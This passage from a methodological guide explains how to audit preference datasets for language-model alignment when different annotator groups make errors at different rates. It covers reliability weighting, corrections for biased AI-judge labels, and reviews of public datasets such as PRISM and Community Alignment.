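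Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, adapt this procedure to language models, with the model's own predictions helping to determine which labels are correct. If P is the model's probability for the recorded choice and η is the annotator's estimated reliability, the confidence in a label is

Pη / (Pη + (1 − P)(1 − η))

The method scores an annotator's reliability as the average confidence in her labels. On MultiPref, a public dataset with 227 annotators, it raised one model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7 to 41.1 percent and another's from 28.8 to 31.8 percent. An AI judge decided the wins, so these scores might not have fallen even if the method had lost minority preferences.

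Cao and colleagues also tested unequal error rates by giving two simulated annotators copies of the same dataset and flipping more and more of the labels in one copy. The estimated reliabilities closely tracked the true ones. But the annotators had no real disagreement, so it was right to assume a shared truth.

Estimated error rates are too high for a group that sincerely disagrees with the majority. Suppose every annotator mistakenly records the opposite of their preferred answer 5 percent of the time, and members of a minority prefer a different answer from the majority on 30 percent of comparisons. Measured against the majority's preferences, the minority's error rate is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 95, or 32 percent. Dawid–Skene models weight each vote by the logarithm of (1 − e)/e, where e is the annotator's error rate. The weight is 2.94 for a member of the majority and 0.75 for a member of the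 minority, so one majority vote outweighs three minority votes.

The same thing happens in RE-PO's formula. If the model gives a choice a probability of 30 percent, the formula gives it a confidence of 79 percent when the annotator's reliability is 0.9, but 48 percent when the choice comes from one of these minority annotators, whose estimated reliability is 0.68. Training moves the model's probability towards the confidence, so the minority annotator's choice still raises that probability, but only about a third as strongly as the same choice from the more trusted annotator.

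Quality weights are harmful under individual truth even when a group does make more mistakes. Flips have already shrunk the group's margin, and quality weights shrink it further, while the unbiased loss corrects for the flips by enlarging it. In the two-group example, giving each of B's votes a weight of 0.8 to reflect its accuracy lowers the pooled rate for X from 0.488 to 0.477.

### Trusting annotators or keeping preferences separate

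Some models go further and reverse some annotators' votes. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) multiply the score difference by a trust value for each annotator. This value resembles the consistency parameter described earlier, except that it can be negative. The model keeps an annotator's choices if the value is positive, gives them little weight if it is near zero, and reverses them if it is negative.

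Reversing every score and every trust value together gives the same probabilities, so the data can't show which version is right. In practice, the learned scores follow the majority of experts. Hosseini and colleagues simulated four experts 200 times. With three reliable experts and one who always opposed the true scores, their method learned the right scores every time and gave the opponent an average trust of −0.84. It learned the reversed scores every time when there were three opponents and one reliable expert.

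The method cannot distinguish annotators who deliberately give wrong answers from those who sincerely disagree with the majority. If a dataset contained only comparisons between blunt and gentle answers, and a quarter of the annotators sincerely preferred blunt ones, the method would count their votes as votes for gentle ones. On a broader dataset, where they disagreed only some of the time, it would probably ignore their votes. When Hosseini and colleagues made an expert reverse only some of its choices, the method assigned that expert a trust value near zero or slightly positive.

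The alternative is to give each group, or each inferred type of annotator, its own scores and combine them afterwards. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* describes mixture methods that do this when nobody has recorded which group each annotator belongs to. It also cites evidence that always choosing the top-scoring answer disproportionately affects underrepresented groups, which is a reason to examine those groups' scores before combining them with the rest.

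| | Trust for each annotator | Separate preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere minority choices | Discounts or reverses them | Keeps them |
| A small group's steady misreading | Discounts or reverses it | Keeps it as if it were a preference |
| Random flips | Discounts the labels | Leaves the group's margin too small |
| Main data requirement | Annotator identities | Many labels for each group |
| Best suited to | Checkable facts and written rules | Questions of taste and value |

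Separate scores still need the flip correction, since a reward model trained only on group B would learn a rate of 0.62. They are also unsteady for small groups. A common solution is to learn shared scores plus an adjustment for each group that stays near zero when the group has few labels. This makes the estimates steadier but pulls those for the smallest groups towards everyone else's.

Developers can still use estimates of annotator reliability on questions of value if they base the estimates on repeated items and items with known answers. Disagreeing with the majority on a contested comparison then doesn't lower an annotator's estimated reliability.

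### Correcting AI labels with a small human sample

Many developers have an AI judge label most of their comparisons. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, correct such labels with a smaller human-labelled sample:

corrected loss = loss on all AI labels − (AI-label loss − human-label loss on the checked sample)

Suppose an AI judge picks the shorter answer in 60 percent of 10,000 comparisons. People also judge a random 500 of these, and they pick the shorter answer in 52 percent while the AI judge picks it in 61 percent. The AI judge overstates the rate by nine points, so subtracting nine from 60 gives a corrected estimate of 51 percent. If the AI judge and the people disagree on 15 percent of the 500 comparisons, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.8 points, compared with 2.2 for the human labels alone.

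The checked comparisons must resemble the unchecked ones. If they come from a different source, Xia and colleagues reweight them by how likely the language model was to produce the answers they contain.

The main experiments simulated a poor judge by flipping 40 percent of the reference labels, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the data. On a summarisation task, ordinary DPO on the mixed labels won 65.0 percent of comparisons, the corrected version won 78.8 percent, and DPO on entirely correct labels won 80.4 percent. A more realistic test used a weak AI model as the judge and a stronger one in place of people. On a dialogue task, the three methods then won 72.3, 79.1 and 83.7 percent of comparisons, respectively.

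These comparisons don't include a model trained only on the checked fifth, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed. Labels from a poor AI judge can make things worse. When the rate being estimated is near 50 percent, this simple correction is less precise than the human labels alone if the judge disagrees with people on more than about a quarter of comparisons.

The check has to be done separately for each group, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the judge picks the shorter answer 60 percent of the time for everyone. People in group A, who supply 80 percent of the comparisons, pick it 65 percent of the time, and people in group B pick it 40 percent of the time. The human average is also 60 percent, so a pooled check finds no bias, even though the judge is five points too low for A and 20 points too high for B.

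Xia and colleagues' loss works on individual comparisons, so in principle it can account for the judge erring differently for the two groups. But only checked comparisons that involve B provide evidence of the judge's errors on B. A random sample of 500 would contain about 100 of these, and if people and the judge disagreed on 30 percent of them, the estimated bias for B would have a standard error of five percentage points. Sampling equal numbers from each group, then reweighting the groups to their proper shares, would reduce the standard error to about three points.

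The framework treats the human checkers' labels as accurate, so any error they make passes into the corrected data. If group B's members flip a fifth of their choices, the correction will move the AI labels towards 62 percent instead of 70. The developer should therefore apply each group's flip correction to the human labels first.

### When to correct, bound or collect again

An auditor often knows only a plausible range for each flip rate. Sensitivity analysis shows whether the conclusion holds throughout those ranges. In the two-group example, the recorded rates are 0.40 in A and 0.62 in B. If A's flip rate is zero, X deserves the higher score whenever B's flip rate is above 10 percent. That threshold rises to 14 percent if A's flip rate is 5 percent, and to 18 percent if A's is 10 percent.

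Suppose the flip rate estimated from repeats is between 0 and 5 percent for A and between 15 and 25 percent for B. The corrected pooled rate then lies between 0.50 and 0.54. X stays ahead across this range but is barely ahead at the lower end, so the auditor can report the ranking with more confidence than the size of the gap. If B's rate could be as low as 8 percent, the ranking would also be in doubt.

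This range accounts only for random flips. If interviews suggest that some members of B misread the question, the auditor should redo the calculation with plausible values of f and m. A validation subsample can narrow the range of plausible values, which repeated labels can't do.

| What the auditor knows | Choice | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's flip rate, to within a few points | Correct | Use the unbiased loss with a rate for each group |
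| A steady lean towards one kind of answer, measured in a validation subsample | Correct | Use separate values of f and m for each group |
| Only a range of flip rates, with the same ranking throughout | Bound | Keep the ranking and report the range of margins |
| A range in which the ranking changes | Bound first, then collect again | Validate more labels for that comparison, and relabel it if the doubt remains |
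| A flip rate of about 40 percent or more | Collect again | Fix the task first, since correction would need at least 25 times as many labels to reach the same precision |
| A group that misread the question, with no validation subsample | Collect again | Reword the question and test it in that group |
| An AI judge that nobody has checked in one of the groups | Collect again | Add human labels from that group before correcting |

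## Auditing a preference dataset from start to finish

An auditor has to measure each group's errors before deciding whether to correct the labels, bound the result or collect the data again. The audit takes six steps.

1. Write down the target value and the target population before looking at any group's results. "The answer that British adults would prefer after reading both carefully" is specific enough to audit, and "the better answer" is not.
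2. List the ways in which the records could miss that target, starting from the survey errors of measurement and representation. Add errors about the people whom a text describes, and answers that nobody had the chance to choose.
3. Check which of these errors the records allow an auditor to measure, and list the others as unmeasured.
4. Measure each error separately in every group, with a standard error.
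5. Calculate what the errors do to the learned ranking, beginning with the pairs of answers on which groups take opposite sides.
6. For each error, correct the labels, collect new ones or disclose the problem.

The auditor has to choose the population first because that choice changes the size of the error. In the two-group example, the recorded rate for response X is 0.488. If the population has the same mix as the pool (60 percent group A and 40 percent group B), the target is 0.52 and the recorded rate is 3.2 percentage points too low. If the population is half A and half B, the target is 0.55 and the recorded rate is 6.2 points too low. An auditor who chose the population after seeing these figures could nearly halve the error without changing the data.

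### Answers that nobody could choose

Some preferences are missing from the data because none of the answers offered matches them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday requests. The researchers had selected the answers to express different values, and people in every country disagreed about which answers they preferred. When 21 language models answered the same requests, their English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41 percent of people's preferences.

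Developers usually sample the candidate answers from such models. On average, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional answer only 15 percent of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers with diverse values at once, the figure rose to 60 percent. (An AI judge sorted the answers, with 80 to 91 percent accuracy on a labelled set, so these shares are approximate.)

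Suppose a bereaved user wants an answer that draws on her faith, but all four candidate responses are secular. She picks the least bad one and would pick it again, so asking her again would reveal no error. No correction formula can recover what she wanted. A "none of these" button would at least show which groups most often lack a response they want.

### Matching each error to the records it needs

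The rows on flips, wording, position and readings follow a list of data requirements by Ghafouri and colleagues.

| Error | Records needed | What to compare between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven selection | Annotators' traits and population figures | Share of labels and share of the population |
| Uneven screening | Labels from people who failed the screen | Pass rates, and the labels of those who passed and failed |
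| Random flips | The same comparison twice from one person | Agreement on repeats |
| Sensitivity to wording | Equivalent items in different words | Differences within each pair of items |
| Choosing by position | A random order that the platform records | How often each position wins |
| Different readings | Several questions about the same answer | Which qualities predict the overall choice |
| Steady mistakes | A random sample measured again by a better method | Share of labels reversed, and in which direction |
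| Missing answers | A "none of these" button | How often people press it |

### What public datasets contain

HH-RLHF is a set of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022, and DICES (2023) contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations. PRISM comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Zhang and colleagues built Community Alignment with their more varied answers. *PluriHarms* and *PRISM-X*, the follow-up to PRISM by Kirk, Liu and colleagues, were both released in 2026. A question mark in the table means an auditor should check the dataset's files or ask the people who made it.

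| Dataset | Annotator identifiers | Demographics | Several raters per item | Repeated items | Instructions | Language | Discarded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | No | ? | No | ? | Almost all English | ? |
| DICES | ? | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| PRISM | Yes | Yes | By chance | By chance | Published, without rules for a good answer | 99% English | No conversations filtered out |
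| Community Alignment | Yes | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 items | ? | ? | Multilingual | ? |
| PluriHarms | Yes | Yes | 100 on every item | No | Published, with two examples | English, US only | ? |
| PRISM-X | Yes, linked to PRISM | Yes | By chance | Same conversations rated and ranked | Published | English speakers | Failed conversations counted |

An auditor can learn almost nothing about groups of annotators from HH-RLHF. Kirk, Liu and colleagues note that it lacks stable user identifiers, so an auditor cannot calculate a group's share of the labels or find one person's habits. The auditor can still check the text, for example to see whether longer answers win more often. DICES includes demographics and several raters per conversation, so an auditor can compare how different groups rated the same conversation, though that comparison alone cannot separate disagreement from error.

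PluriHarms is much better for comparing groups, because all 100 raters judged the same 150 prompts. But nobody rated the same prompt twice, so an auditor cannot estimate flip rates. The instructions give an example for each end of the scale, a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and one about trafficking children for 100. These do not work as anchoring vignettes, because raters were told the scores instead of choosing them, and almost nobody would disagree about either example. PluriHarms also aimed to take 64 percent of its prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels, so its error rates would probably overstate those for everyday requests.

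In Community Alignment, ten annotators give an estimate of the overall split on one item with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so comparing groups requires pooling many items. The dataset also includes written explanations for 44 percent of the annotations. An auditor can read a random sample of these explanations from each group to look for misunderstandings, though people who explain their choices may differ from those who don't.

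An auditor can also check Community Alignment for a lean towards agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that in the English part of the dataset, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 16.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 15.7 percent. This is good evidence against a large overall lean, though groups could lean in opposite directions and cancel each other out. The 9,432 comparisons come from 3,144 choices among four answers, with each choice counted as three pairs, so an auditor who treated the pairs as independent would overstate the precision of these percentages.

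None of this helps much with errors about the people a text describes. PRISM has a language tag for every text, but Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues have no information on which varieties of English the texts contain. To check whether annotators misjudged a dialect, an auditor would have to find texts in that dialect and then recruit its speakers to relabel them.

### Two 2026 releases that need a different audit

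*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) presents about 500,000 comparisons that represent people in 20 countries. Language models wrote the requests, preferred answers and rejected answers to fit the survey responses of 2,000 people. Those people did not compare the answers themselves, so an auditor cannot calculate a flip rate. The auditor can instead look for errors in the original survey, such as overstated religiousness, and errors that the language models introduced.

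The researchers' check gives a rough idea of the second kind. A classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from with 89 percent accuracy using the survey answers and 78 percent using the generated comparisons. The true loss may be larger, because the models were also given each person's demographic profile and may have based some comparisons on generalizations about such people. The described recipe yields only 410,000 comparisons (five for each of 2,000 respondents in each of 41 question groups), so an auditor should ask where the others came from.

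*Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, defines what annotators should judge more clearly than most datasets do. Annotators judge whether a model's response is safe in a particular place, consult written standards in borderline cases and can answer "unsure". But the demographic information collected varied by region, and the Indian part had only four annotators for each of three language groups, so one unusually strict person could account for a quarter of a group's labels.

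### PRISM, step by step

PRISM contains 68,371 ratings that 1,500 people gave to answers from 21 models. Participants wrote their own requests and moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately gave no rules for what makes an answer good, so the natural target value is individual truth.

The population is harder to state. In Britain and the United States, the researchers sought samples of 300 people each that matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran 33 studies in individual countries and set quotas so that each region had a similar number of people. The full dataset doesn't represent any population that exists, so an auditor should pick a real one, such as adults in the United States.

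| Error | What the published figures give | Where the data run out |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Participants were Prolific workers who were fluent in English and used a laptop or desktop computer | People without these never appear |
| Selection | Census-matched samples for the United Kingdom and the United States | Samples elsewhere have at most a balance of men and women |
| Random flips | 44 identical repeats with gaps of at least 15 points | The figures omit the repeats with smaller gaps, so they give no rate |
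| Different readings | Ratings of qualities such as fluency and factuality | People rated these only for the model they liked best |
| AI-written text | None of 100 inspected texts looked AI-written | The check did not cover the ratings |
| Steady mistakes | Nothing | Nobody has measured a random sample again |

An auditor could use the public files to supply one piece of this missing information by counting every identical repeat, including those with small gaps. But the result would mostly describe greetings and other stock exchanges, since people rarely receive the same long answer twice.

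PRISM-X offers a partial substitute. Two years later, 530 of the participants talked to four models at once, then rated and ranked the conversations. The two orderings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.57, so if there were no ties, 78.5 percent of the pairs came out in the same order both times. Treating the rating and the ranking as two independent answers gives a flip rate of about 12 percent. This estimate would be biased downward if people remembered their ratings, and upward by ties and real differences between the two tasks. It is also for whole conversations rather than single answers, and it pools all participants, though an auditor could repeat the calculation by group from the released data.

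The follow-up also allows a direct check on nonresponse. The researchers already had profiles and ratings for the 970 people who did not take part, so the auditor can compare them with the 530 who did. Each model's screen position was random, so the auditor can also compare position effects. Overall, people gave the top rank to the model in the last position 28.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

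On the fifth step, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues have published more about selection than about error. They repeatedly let small panels choose a single model for everyone in the US sample. Panels of 100 white participants tended to choose models that the whole sample liked better than those chosen by representative panels of 100. But non-white participants did worse under the all-white panels. An auditor who looked only at average satisfaction would have favoured the all-white panels.

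The published figures do not allow a similar calculation for flips. If one group's flip rate were 5 percent and another's 20 percent, the second group's labels would count for a third less, and the figures would not show it. The ratings also do not show how many people chose a model because it was fun to provoke, a possibility the researchers raise.

An auditor with an American target population can therefore weight the US sample, try a range of flip rates for each group and report which rankings stay the same throughout. Correcting consistent mistakes requires new data, and the auditor should disclose what the dataset doesn't cover.

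### An error budget for the two-group example

An error budget divides the gap between a recorded result and its target among the causes. For a population that is half group A and half group B, the target is 0.55, and the recorded rate of 0.488 is 0.062 below it. The gap exists because group B has too small a share of the pool and a fifth of its votes are flipped.

| Order of repairs | Start | After the first repair | After both | Assigned to selection | Assigned to noise |
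|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, then noise | 0.488 | 0.510 | 0.550 | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Noise, then weights | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.550 | 0.030 | 0.032 |

The split depends on the order because each repair changes how much the other one achieves. Weighting moves a tenth of the total weight from A to B. If it comes first, B's recorded rate is 0.62 and A's is 0.40, so the move adds 0.1 × 0.22, or 0.022, to the overall rate. If the noise has already been corrected, B's rate is 0.70, and the same move adds 0.1 × 0.30, or 0.030. Correcting the noise raises B's rate by 0.08, which adds 0.032 when B has 40 percent of the weight and 0.040 when it has half. Each repair therefore adds 0.1 × 0.08, or 0.008, more when it comes second, and this happens only because B is both underrepresented and noisy.

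The clearest report gives 0.022 for selection alone, 0.032 for noise alone and 0.008 for their interaction. A developer who can make only one repair can then see that correcting the noise would help more. Averaging over the two orders of correction gives 0.026 and 0.036, but these averages don't match the effect of any repair a developer could make. With four causes there are 24 possible orders, so reporting a range for each cause is more practical.

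The auditor should also report standard errors for the budget. If B's flip rate were estimated from 200 repeats, the 0.040 attributed to noise would have a standard error of about 0.009. In a dataset of that size, sampling error matters as much as the choice of order.

### How many repeats a new collection needs

Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter observe that survey researchers fix the sample size in advance, while machine-learning teams often keep labelling until accuracy stops rising or the money runs out. Overall accuracy can level off long before a small group has enough labels to check.

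Suppose an auditor wants to detect a difference between two groups whose flip rates are 20 and 10 percent. Members of these groups would agree with themselves on 68 and 82 percent of repeats, respectively. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about 150 repeated comparisons per group give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, if all the repeats are independent.

They won't be, because a careless annotator is careless on many items. The usual adjustment multiplies the sample by a design effect:

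design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of repeats per annotator and ρ is the correlation between repeats from the same annotator. The last column assumes m = 15 and ρ = 0.1.

| Flip rates to tell apart | Agreement on repeats | Independent repeats per group | Repeats per group with clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 68% and 82% | 150 | 360, from 24 annotators |
| 20% and 15% | 68% and 74.5% | 760 | About 1,820, from 122 annotators |

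Spreading the repeats over more annotators reduces the total number needed. If each annotator does five repeats, the comparison in the first row takes 210 repeats from 42 annotators. An auditor who doesn't know the correlation can estimate it in a pilot.

Repeats should be a random sample of the ordinary comparisons, since greetings would inflate the rate at which people reverse their choices and obvious choices would lower it. A new collection also needs a validation subsample of about 300 labels per group to catch mistakes people make consistently. Having everyone answer a core set of perhaps 50 comparisons would make groups directly comparable. With 100 people from each group, the standard error for each group on each core comparison is at most 5 percentage points.

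The annotation form can create errors. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe surveys in which a "yes" leads to follow-up questions and some respondents learn to say "no" to avoid them. If marking an answer as harmful opens five more questions, annotators on piece rates have a reason to mark it harmless. Asking the same number of questions after either choice removes that reason. The platform should also record whether annotators saw a suggested label, because people tend to leave wrong suggestions uncorrected.

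### Many groups and small intersections

Ten groups make 45 pairs, and testing every pair at the 5 percent level would produce about two false alarms even if the groups were identical. The auditor can instead choose the comparisons of interest in advance and divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent, and distinguishing 68 percent from 82 percent requires about 250 independent repeats per group instead of 150. The report can include any further comparisons as leads for a later study.

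Combining demographic traits quickly leaves few people in each group. In a sample of 300, a group that makes up 12 percent of the population has 36 members. About 18 are women, and if a third of those women are over 55, only six older women remain. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM is too small to test so many sparse combinations.

Merging small groups can produce a category that mostly represents one of them. In PRISM, 94 percent of the participants in the Middle East category are from Israel, so an auditor could learn little about Egypt or Iran from that category's average. A better plan is to recruit extra people for two or three intersections where interviews or earlier results suggest a problem. For the others, the auditor can use a multilevel model.

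### Process records and privacy

Process records, which survey researchers call paradata, include the time spent on each screen, the device used and any changes of answer. They can show where people rush or hesitate, and a platform can act on them during the task. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite a survey experiment in which a message to slow down worked without making people quit. For group audits, such a message is better than deleting fast workers afterwards, because it keeps them in the pool.

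The same records can expose people, and so can demographics. PluriHarms includes ten demographic traits for each of its 100 raters. Even if every trait had only two equally common values and the traits were unrelated, about 90 percent of the raters would have a unique combination. A colleague who knew that someone took part might be able to find that person's ratings, even though the traits don't reveal names.

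PRISM took care to protect participants' privacy. It replaced names with codes, checked the texts for personal information, offered "prefer not to say" on demographic questions, let people withdraw their data and banned attempts to identify anyone. It still warns that a risk remains, because the conversations cover subjects such as abortion and disputes at work.

A developer can reduce the risk further by publishing only broad age bands and regions and keeping exact traits and timings under restricted access. An outside auditor could run the calculations on the restricted data and publish only group totals, leaving out groups of fewer than, say, ten people. This protects individuals but hides error rates for the smallest groups, so the auditor should list the omitted groups in the report.

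### What to disclose

PRISM's documentation follows the data statement, a format that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018. It covers why the researchers collected the data, the language, the people who wrote and judged the texts, and the circumstances of collection. The researchers also report two cyberattacks that interrupted participants' sessions. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter ask developers to release their instructions, screenshots of the interface, the rules for selecting annotators and, more tentatively, demographics.

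These items describe how the data came about, but a reader who wants to judge group-varying error also needs results. A useful disclosure would add:

- the target value and target population, with the date when the developer fixed them
- the number of annotators and labels in each group
- each group's pass rate on every screen, and the number of discarded labels with the reason
- each group's agreement on repeats, the delay between the two answers and the standard error
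- the share of rechecked labels that changed in each group, and the direction of the changes
- the models and settings that produced the candidate answers
- the errors that nobody measured

Discarded labels deserve particular attention because an outsider can't reconstruct them or see whose views a filter removed.

### Whether audits cost too much

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that repeats and other checks are too expensive for large collections. They reply that even a small set of repeats is informative, but admit that nobody knows the minimum needed to improve the data.

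The work an audit takes depends mainly on the number of groups, so it is proportionally much greater for small datasets. With ten groups, 360 repeats per group make 3,600 comparisons. Rechecking 300 labels per group adds 3,000 rechecks, and if each takes five times as long as an ordinary comparison, the whole audit takes as long as 18,600 comparisons. This is 8 percent of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment but almost twice the size of a dataset of 10,000.

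A small project can audit two groups instead, which takes the equivalent of 3,720 comparisons. It can also return to earlier participants. The 530 people in PRISM-X earned £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total before platform fees and staff time. At that rate, a 15-minute session of repeats for the same number of people would cost about £1,600.

The objection is therefore reasonable for a small research dataset with many groups, but weak for a company that trains a widely used model. It doesn't apply to the instructions, screening rules and counts of discarded labels, which a developer can save as the work goes along.
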